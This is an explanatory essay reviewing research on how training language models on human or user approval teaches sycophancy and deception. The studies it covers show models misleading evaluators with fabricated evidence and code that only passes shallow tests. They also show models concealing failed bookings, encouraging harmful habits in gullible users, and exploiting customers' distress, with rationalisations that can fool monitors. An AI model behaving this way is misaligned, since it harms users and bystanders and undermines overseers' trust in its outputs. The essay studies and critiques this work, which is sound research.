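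Anthropic used ratings differently from the way OpenAI did in its update. When a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Claude, the conversation is shared with Anthropic. Anthropic searched these conversations for cases where older models had been sycophantic and used them to test the new ones. A conversation in which a user gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up can still be a useful test, because the grader decides whether the answer was good. This collection leaves out flattery that nobody rated, though the random sample of conversations can still include it.

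The grader checks, among other things, whether Claude is willing to push back and whether its praise is proportionate. Anthropic also counts it as a fault when Claude confidently judges someone's partner after hearing only one side. A grader could apply the same standard to the assistant's reply to the woman who was left off the email. Even without information about the manager's request, it could flag that the assistant had no basis for saying the colleague felt threatened.

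## Two experiments in training models on fallible approval

An experiment can show the effects of training on approval more clearly than the withdrawn ChatGPT update, because researchers can compare the same model before and after training. In 2024, one team ran such an experiment with paid evaluators and another ran one with simulated users. Both found that training on approval taught models to mislead. Other researchers have since found serious faults in the experiment with evaluators, and the other included no real people.

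### Correct, approved and rewarded

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguished three measures of an output:

- The *true reward* is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is not.
- The *human reward* is the verdict of a person who has limited time to check.
- The *proxy reward* is an automatic score that stands in for human verdicts during training.

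A developer who wants correct outputs trains the model on a proxy for correctness and usually checks the result by asking people. If the proxy and the people share a weakness, such as trusting any argument that contains statistics, a model that learns to exploit that weakness will also fool the people who check it.

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a text of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. The wrong answer was the one that had tempted the most people. In the programming task, another model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for that problem, an average of 34.

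They trained the reading model separately on two proxies. One was a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own questions. For programming there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the proxy rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's, and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness.

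For the human reward, 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the text in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and proxy reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
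|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed, and with the Chatbot Arena proxy it fell by 1.8 points. The last column gives the *false positive* rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from the model failing different questions. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

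On these numbers, training would also reduce a developer's supply of corrections. With the Chatbot Arena proxy, evaluators declined to accept about 53 of every 100 wrong answers before training and about 30 afterwards, so the developer would get 44% fewer corrections from a model that was no more accurate. The counts of 53 and 30 overstate how many errors people caught, because they include answers that evaluators were merely unsure about.

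The evaluators remained careful, spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and writing slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and proxy, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the true reward. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the proxies. But approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the model had learned to pick the right answer without learning to explain it well, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer who judged the models by approval alone could have rejected the more accurate one.

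### How the wrong answers convinced people

Before training, the reading model often argued badly for its wrong answers. It might switch from defending one option to defending the other, or cite irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were consistent, and their logical mistakes were harder to spot. It also picked out fragments of the text that seemed to support a wrong answer, or made up evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with economic statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, and an evaluator agreed with it because of them.

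The trained programming model made fewer of the mistakes evaluators usually look for first. Its incorrect programs were also harder to read because they had fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. Those tests were simple, and the model had learned to pass simple tests. One of its programs passed all three tests an evaluator wrote but only 32.6% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.1% of the official tests but was less likely to be approved, because its clear structure let evaluators see that it had missed a condition.

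The researchers then tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than chance, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. A detector that works on planted deception may therefore fail on misleading habits that a model picks up in training.

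### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that they had planned to build on this experiment. When they reran the reading task, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Even before this training, the model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5% of the time.

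This happened because the training code cut each text to its first 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one was still enough to answer the question. It was not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, and none of the text.

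Under these conditions, training could hardly reward correct answers. The model usually had to guess, and the reward model could not distinguish good guesses from bad ones. It could still give higher scores to arguments that sounded convincing, so the model learned to produce them.

Chandna and colleagues first repeated the original training with the Chatbot Arena proxy and again saw the reward rise while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full text and replaced Llama 2, which could not read texts that long, with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and revised the reward model's instructions. With these changes, both accuracy and the proxy reward rose, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

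In a further run, they kept the newer model and instructions but brought back the shortened texts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full texts mattered. They report that reward hacking was already absent in this run, which suggests that the original result was fragile. But they counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell while the reward rose. A model can keep guessing with the same accuracy while arguing for its guesses more and more persuasively. This run therefore does not rule out Wen and colleagues' main finding, that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same.

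The critique has other gaps, which Chandna and colleagues acknowledge. They repaired only one of the three versions of the experiment, partly because each run needed eight expensive processors for about three days. They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's wrong answers were. That model still got 28% of questions wrong. If people accepted 70.2% of those answers, as in the original experiment, they would accept about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions. With an untrained model that is wrong 51% of the time, and whose wrong answers people accept 46.7% of the time, they would accept about 24. So even in this bad case, people would end up with slightly fewer false beliefs, although they would be worse at catching each error.

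The programming task had milder faults. The training program cut off the descriptions of about a third of the problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest the limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder for people to check. They would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the training.

### What survives of the result

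*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. Wen and colleagues say they deliberately built flaws into the reward but never intended the model to deceive people. They withheld the text from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check a long document. They add that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They describe the experiment as a *model organism*, an artificial case that researchers create to study a fault.

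This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which says it studied "a standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasts its methods with experiments designed to produce bad behaviour. The paper does not mention the shortened texts. A commenter on the forum post notes that later papers have cited the result as a natural example of misalignment.

The defence also fits one fault better than the other. A judge in a hurry might well reward an argument without checking it, though the evaluators in the study at least had the text for three minutes. But a judge's lack of time does not explain why the model would answer without reading the text. Most developers would consider that a bug and fix it. The reading results are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training makes models more misleading.

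They are better evidence about people, because the training, whatever its faults, produced arguments that persuaded paid, experienced readers who had the text and a financial reason to be right. The model had learned to write for a judge who could not check its arguments, but they also worked on readers with some ability to do so. The programming result is more reliable because the proxy resembled what evaluators really did and the known faults are smaller, but it comes from ten students and still needs an independent repeat.

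The condition that Chandna and colleagues call a bug also arises when people use an assistant for advice. Neither the woman left off the email nor the assistant knows about the manager's request, so she cannot reward the true explanation when she rates the answer and could reward a convincing false one instead. The reading experiment may be a better guide to such conversations than to training in which the developer can supply the missing text.

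### Learning from simulated users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products as a result of user feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on that kind of feedback, which Carroll co-led.

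The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. It talked to simulated users, played by language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. They trained the model on these conversations, then repeated the whole cycle. They did this in four settings.

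| Setting | Why bad behaviour earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Users wanted approval for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking tickets and tables | The booking tool failed, and users could not see the error | To claim success, or to talk users out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | Users who went ahead had a good experience | To leave out the risks |
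| Political questions | Users liked agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

In the third setting, a user might ask whether to try smoking or online gambling. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. In one therapy-style conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more tickets, and the model called the plan clever. The model learned to manipulate without being shown examples, because its replies varied slightly by chance and training favoured the ones that simulated users liked. Models from another family, including one more than three times as large, learned similar behaviour.

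The booking setting is the closest to Lang and colleagues' example of deceptive inflation, in which an assistant hides failed installations.

### Two users in a hundred

In these first runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this least realistic for the therapy-style conversations, where many people would prefer a hard truth to praise for a habit they know is bad, so they divided those users into two groups. *Gameable* users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the habit, and their profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users gave good ratings to sound advice, and their profiles described them as independent.

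Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Some invented ratings show why training favours this behaviour.

| Habit of the model | Rating from gameable users (2%) | Rating from other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 4 | 7 | 6.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
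| Encourages only gameable users | 9 | 7 | 7.04 |

If the model had to treat everyone alike, honesty would easily get the most reward. But if it can tell the groups apart, it gets the most reward by treating them differently. Making the gameable group smaller reduces the gain but does not remove it.

The model can learn to target gameable users without a profile that calls them gullible. In one follow-up, the only difference between the groups was their favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to target the gameable users even faster. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first. In another follow-up, both groups began with identical messages, and the model had to work out who was gameable during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those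 with other users.

The rate of mistakes should depend on how common gameable users are. With the ratings in the table, encouragement gains five points from a gameable user and loses five from anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, a slight hint that a user is gameable is enough. If 2% are, the hint must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. The follow-ups used groups of equal size, while the experiment with 2% gave the model clear descriptions of each user's character. Together they support the conclusion that a model can learn to target a rare group it can easily recognise, but they do not show whether it would do so from faint hints.

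Real assistants may have more than faint hints, though. Many store information from earlier conversations, and people who ask for personal advice often describe their fears and habits in detail.

### Why averages and spot checks miss the harm

A developer who saw the average rating in the table rise from 6.94 to 7.04 might release the new model. Dividing the ratings by type of user would not help much, because the group that the model is harming would show the largest increase in satisfaction, from 4 to 9.

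Someone reading a sample of conversations may also miss the harmful behaviour. If one in twenty conversations with a general assistant resembled therapy, and 2% of those involved a gameable user, only one conversation in a thousand would contain it. A person who read a hundred at random would have a 90% chance of seeing no examples. Testers who write their own questions would do no better unless they sounded like the users the model had learned to target.

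Standard tests have the same weakness. Williams and colleagues ran a test for offensive language and two tests of sycophancy. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, and the other checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user says they like it. After training in the therapy-style setting with 2% of users gameable, the model scored no differently from the original. Even when all users were gameable during training, the scores often did not change.

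A more promising check is to look at conversations like the ones used in training. The researchers showed such conversations to an AI judge, which could usually recognise when a model openly encouraged a harmful habit or an extreme political view. It was less reliable when a model subtly steered someone away from booking or left out a risk. Outside auditors would also struggle to run this check, because they would need access to the kinds of conversation the developer trained on.

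### Adding safety examples or an AI judge

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies during training. In one, they mixed in examples from standard safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. This did little to reduce harmful encouragement in the therapy-style conversations, but it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and offensive-language tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy was working. The model probably learned to behave well on questions that resembled the safety examples and kept its other habits for users who rewarded them.

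The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to read the conversations and reject harmful ones before they entered the training data. In different versions, the researchers simply asked GPT-4o-mini whether the model's behaviour was harmful, gave it a list of written principles, or had it grade harm on a five-point scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

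In the booking setting, the filter mostly stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. But the model then learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge let many of these replies through, even though it had been shown the failed booking and told that users could not see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

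A filter can have this effect even if it works fairly well. Suppose that of 100 well-rated bad replies, 80 are lies and 20 are subtle attempts to change the user's mind. If the judge rejects 95% of the lies and 20% of the subtle attempts, 4 lies and 16 subtle attempts remain. The model now sees far fewer bad examples, but four-fifths of them teach the behaviour that is harder to detect.

The filter was much better at recognising harm in the therapy-style and political conversations, yet the model still learned harmful habits there. The model had trained only on borderline replies that the judge considered acceptable. Among those, the more encouraging ones probably got better ratings, so each round could make the model slightly more encouraging. Rejecting a conversation keeps it out of the training data but does not stop the model from giving similar replies to users.

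The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. The model rarely expressed an intention to exploit the user, and almost always argued that encouraging the habit was good for them. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) later used a similar training method to study such rationalisations and how they can fool an AI monitor that reads them.

### Annotators and users as teachers

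Annotators can be misled too, but a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. If 2% of annotators had the tastes of the gameable users in the table, the model could not identify them, and honesty would earn the best average rating. Williams and colleagues point out one exception, which is that when annotators chat with the model themselves, their messages may reveal something it can exploit.

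An annotator can also recognise that a reply is bad for the user even though the user liked it. An annotator reading the pharmacist's conversation doesn't want to buy lottery tickets and can easily see that the advice is terrible. But annotators don't know what happens after the conversation, and they may not share users' priorities. Han and colleagues give these reasons for training directly on users' reactions. In their experiments at Meta, replies that were likely to get a heart also tended to be helpful.

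The same replies tended to do worse on safety. Hearts were concentrated in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonding with the chatbot. Conversations of this last kind are probably where an assistant would encounter many of the people Williams and colleagues worry about. Companies nevertheless have a commercial reason to train on hearts. Han and colleagues found that a ten-point increase in the share of a new user's messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week. This link may not be causal, since people who already like a chatbot are more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

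*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another team at Meta, describes 15 generations of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team based the main reward on annotators' preferences because users' reactions remained unreliable even after extensive filtering. It tried several reactions, including hearts and written comments, but ended up using only two, whether someone continued the conversation within ten minutes and whether they gave a thumbs-up. It used these only to help choose training examples. The team considers it an open question how best to train on such reactions.

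However, annotators teach ethics only if the developer asks them about it. Nie and colleagues had annotators rank replies by how engaging they were, and report that new models increased one measure of users' engagement by up to 19.4%. The team handled safety separately. Using paid annotators makes it harder for a model to exploit one person's weaknesses, but the model can still learn to hold people's attention in general.

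| | Annotators | Users |
|---|---|---|
| What the model knows about the judge | Usually nothing | Often a great deal |
| Exploits it can learn | Those that work on most judges | Also those that work on a few people |
| Stake in the answer | None | Their own plans, money or feelings |
| What they can report about the outcome | Only what the conversation shows | Sometimes what happened afterwards |
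| Standard of judgement | The developer's instructions | Whatever they like or want |

### How far simulated users stand for real ones

Williams and colleagues decided in advance which users would reward harmful replies, so their experiment shows what training does when such users exist, but not how many there are. They acknowledge that some details are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and users who took a risk always had a good experience. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it is.

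At least a few such users probably exist. Before OpenAI's update, people were already writing to its leaders to praise a chatbot that had encouraged their delusions. But a small group's influence on training also depends on how often its members give ratings. The simulated users in the experiment rated every reply, while most real users rarely rate anything. If gameable users make up 2% of users but give ratings five times as often as others, they supply about 9% of the ratings. If they rate a fifth as often, they supply about 0.4%.

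Language models also differ from the people they imitate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who worked with AI agents on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave consistently more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models were not necessarily more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research in which models playing users were too predictable, cooperative and well organised.

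It is hard to tell which way these differences push the result. A predictable user who describes their character clearly is easier to target than a real person, so the experiment may make targeting look too easy. But real users can reveal far more over months of conversation, and commercial models are much better than an 8-billion-parameter model at using that information. Simulation can also hide harm to a minority. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites evidence that tests with simulated users obscure differences between demographic groups. A developer could not safely use such tests to show that an assistant treats everyone well.

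Williams and colleagues did not test their method on real people, which would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They cited Wen and colleagues' study as human evidence for a similar effect. They argued that annotators should be harder to exploit than users, so the study probably understated the effect. That argument is much weaker now that Carroll and others have found the faults in the reading task, so the two experiments should not count as confirming each other.

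Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested part of the result on newer models, without training them on feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, they had 15 models act as customer assistants for fictional companies. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who said money was extremely tight could choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. The assistant recommended the refund all 20 times without the instruction, but when told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

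Fourteen of the models promoted the company's choice, and twelve of them used a customer's distress or money problems to do so. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, promoting it in at most 2.1% of replies. To check that the models were responding to the customer's weakness, Jiang and colleagues compared each message with one that stated the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Among the nine open models, the instruction increased exploitative replies by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for customers with plenty, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to were not targeted more than others, and those who knew little about the subject were targeted less than those who knew a lot.

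The study shows that many newer models can turn a customer's weakness into a sales argument when given a reason to. In this case the reason was an instruction, so the study does not show that user feedback would teach models to exploit people. But user ratings could supply such a reason without an explicit instruction.

The study also found that exploitative sales arguments are hard to detect. AI judges without special training recognised them with an average accuracy of at most 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on labelled examples reached 79%, but they did worse on kinds of weakness missing from the examples. Customers may not notice either. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and others in which people took advice from a version of GPT-4o with a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the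 adviser as helpful.

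## Advice about quarrels, where one side is absent

Hidden sales arguments put the customer at risk, but bad advice about a quarrel can also harm someone who never sees the conversation.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models take the user's side and how this affects the user. They studied *social sycophancy*, or affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image, even when the user has made no checkable claim. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the model replies that she did what was right for her, the reply contradicts her but still flatters her.

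### How often models side with the user

Cheng and colleagues gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Another model classified the replies. The *action endorsement rate* is the share of replies that affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that took an explicit position.

| Prompts | People | Models, on average |
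|---|---|---|
| 3,027 open-ended requests for advice | 39% | 48% higher |
| 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom readers had voted to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about possibly harmful actions | Not given | 47% |

The statements in the last row included plans to lie about having sent some documents and to paste a former supervisor's signature onto new work.

Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They label each model's result with its difference from the human rate, which suggests that these figures are percentage points. The models would then have affirmed about 87% of the actions in the first row, or about 58% if the figures are relative increases.

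The figure for Reddit readers is 0% because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers had lost the vote. Individual readers may well have disagreed with the result. A model that condemned every user would also get a perfect score on these posts, so a developer who trained on this test alone could end up with an assistant that is unfair to its users.

A typical model took an explicit position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful actions, and it endorsed 47% of those. That is about one in ten of all the statements, which is less alarming than 47% but still a lot of approval for plans to deceive or harm someone.

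### Three experiments on people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels, adapted from Reddit posts where voters had sided against the poster but GPT-4o had supported the poster. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI.

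In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a model over eight rounds. The sycophantic version affirmed users about as often as leading commercial models do, so the level of flattery was realistic.

| Effect of affirmation, compared with criticism | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Participant's own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
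| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. The effects were smallest for real quarrels, where affirmation raised people's belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by half a point. In the messages participants wrote, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

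The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval, so they do not show how much affirmation hardened people and how much criticism softened them. They also measured people's intentions just after a single conversation, and some of those who meant to apologise may never have done so.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality. They had more trust in the sycophantic model's ability and integrity, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They trusted a reply less when they thought an AI rather than a person had written it, but it influenced their judgement of the quarrel just as much. A warm tone made no significant difference to that judgement, so making an assistant sound colder is unlikely to help.

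Participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair", and affirmation had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as objective. Stanford's account of the study (2026) suggests that the models' wording helps explain why users did not notice the flattery, since the models seldom told users outright that they were right. One user asked about having pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

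The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A reader who had not considered that point of view herself is unlikely to notice the omission.

### Would a friend have done the same?

Science published Meng's comment on the study, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, in July 2026. Meng accepts that affirmation made people less willing to make amends, and calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences, but questions the comparison with people. The main objection, quoted in Simanaitis's blog post *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), is that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk to each other in real life, where they flatter each other too. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic assistant could seem less empathetic and attract fewer users.

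In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues reply that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. They chose strangers with no stake in the quarrel because users often treat AI as a neutral outsider, and they got similar results when paid online workers made the judgements. They leave open whether friends and relatives would differ from AI more or less than strangers do.

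Meng's objection weakens the claim that AI flatters more than people do, but it does not affect the experiments, which compared one AI reply with another. A friend who takes your side also differs from an assistant because she may know the other person and have to live with the consequences if the quarrel gets worse.

### Why more feedback makes the error worse

When the woman left off the email asks for advice, nobody has both a reason and the means to correct the assistant. She is pleased with the answer, and the colleague never sees it.

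Suppose an assistant judges 100 quarrels, and the user is in the wrong in half of them. It gets 80% of each half right. Users object to half of all criticism, deserved or not, and never object to support.

| Assistant's verdict | Cases | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Criticises a user who is in the wrong | 40 | 20 |
| Criticises a user who is in the right | 10 | 5 |
| Supports a user who is in the right | 40 | 0 |
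| Supports a user who is in the wrong | 10 | 0 |

A developer who treats these objections as corrections will teach the assistant to withdraw 20 fair criticisms along with 5 unfair ones. The 10 cases in which it wrongly blamed an absent person produce no corrections. Even if users objected to every undeserved criticism and to nothing else, training could remove the errors that hurt users but would leave the errors that hurt other people.

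Collecting more ratings does not help, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. Suppose 55% of users prefer an affirming answer to a fair one. With 11 independent ratings, the majority will favour the affirming answer about 63% of the time. With 101 ratings this rises to 84%, and with 1,001 to more than 99.9%. Training on thumbs-up ratings probably helped make the withdrawn ChatGPT update sycophantic in this way.

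Real conversations contain the same one-sided pressure. Anthropic found that users pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Some criticised Claude's first assessment, and others added a lot of detail from their own side. Extra detail is normally a good reason to revise an answer, so this kind of pressure is hard for a model to resist. In some of the resulting errors, Claude agreed outright that the other person was at fault. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness, which could lead to unwelcome attention for someone who had only been polite.

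### A bystander in a simulated world

An assistant that acts for its user can harm other people even if it never flatters the user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, leaving the rest of the team nowhere to meet. The manager sees a well-organised calendar and so has no reason to correct the assistant.

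To measure this kind of harm, they use *empowerment*, which is how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Formally, it is the mutual information between the person's next few actions and the state of the world afterwards:

*E* = *I*(actions over the next *H* steps; state after *H* steps)

Suppose someone on a grid picks one of four directions at random. If each direction leads to a different square, an observer who knows the choice can tell which of the four squares the person will reach, and empowerment over one step is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the directions, the person stays put half the time, and empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes block all four, empowerment is zero.

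Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole run, giving later steps less weight. They compare the total under a trained assistant with the total under one that acts at random. If the trained assistant leaves the bystander with less, it has *disempowered* them. They prove that this must happen if the assistant often enough chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense, and the resulting losses outweigh any gains the bystander makes elsewhere. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but it shows that the harm depends on the assistant's choices as well as on how crowded the space is.

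The simulation uses a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal, and get a new one when they arrive. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help them reach it. Neither reward took the bystander into account. The table shows in how many of 100 random layouts each assistant disempowered the bystander.

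| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise user's empowerment | Trained to help with user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any loss, however small. If Yang and colleagues applied it that way, an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score about 50%, so most of these figures are unremarkable. The exception is the assistant that scored 96%, which Yang and colleagues suggest treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to get rid of it. The other assistant had learned to expect a bystander who moved around, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

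In some layouts the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them never helped the user. An assistant that leaves out the absent person's side of a quarrel also does harm by omission.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant equally for the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But users reached their goals significantly less often. Users would therefore have given higher ratings to the assistant that ignored the bystander.

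The simulated bystanders could not complain, bargain or change their habits, and their world had only 25 squares, so the study doesn't show how often real assistants harm other people. It also measures control rather than welfare, so it would miss the harm to a colleague who keeps all her options but loses her reputation.

### Principles that do not wait for a complaint

A developer can instead write down how a model should treat people outside the conversation and train it to that standard. The absent person then does not have to complain before the model learns to consider them.

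*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models. It distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should follow, such as users, from people whose interests Claude should only take into account. When a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, it says Claude should act like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. Claude should weigh how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests.

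Askell and colleagues tell Claude not to create false impressions by selective emphasis, and to avoid "empty validation". These honesty rules also apply to quarrels. An answer that mentions only the woman's side of the email could break the first rule even if every sentence in it were true.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes a similar conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm, such as when a user wants help harming another person. The model should follow instructions unless they fall into specific categories that require it to refuse or give a safer answer. Unfair advice about a colleague is unlikely to fall into such a category, so the rules against sycophancy matter more here. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026), which could help when a user presents a guess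 about someone's motives as a fact. OpenAI revised the document again in October (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

### Whether models follow them

Writing a principle down does not ensure that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) points to significant gaps between developers' rules and their models' behaviour, and uses the sycophantic ChatGPT update as an example.

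Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the *Model Spec*. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The improvement over GPT-4o is probably real, but the test averages fewer than three conversations per point, and these are simple everyday requests with no attempt to trick the model. OpenAI had also changed the *Model Spec* since training the older models. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers and got the highest score, so it may have favoured its own reading of the rules. The overall scores do not show how well the models treated absent people.

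Anthropic's work on relationship advice is more directly relevant. Claude graded the training answers against the constitution, so an answer could lose marks for being unfair to a partner even if the user would have loved it. The next model also improved on other subjects, perhaps partly because of other changes to its training. In one test conversation, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. An older model changed its answer under pressure, while the new one said that the texts were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

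The new model did better there by using information the user had given it. A principle can't supply facts the user doesn't know, such as the manager's request, but it can lead the assistant to ask whether the colleague might have had another reason. Principles are also harder to apply when unfairness is visible only across many decisions.

Companies may have little commercial reason to enforce such principles, since people in the experiments preferred the sycophantic model. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before companies release a model.

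### Whose decision is it?

One objection to written principles is that they let a company override people's judgement of their own lives. A woman who asks for help with a message to her sister has known her sister for decades, while the assistant has only read a paragraph about the sister. The woman may reasonably resent being told to consider her sister's feelings.

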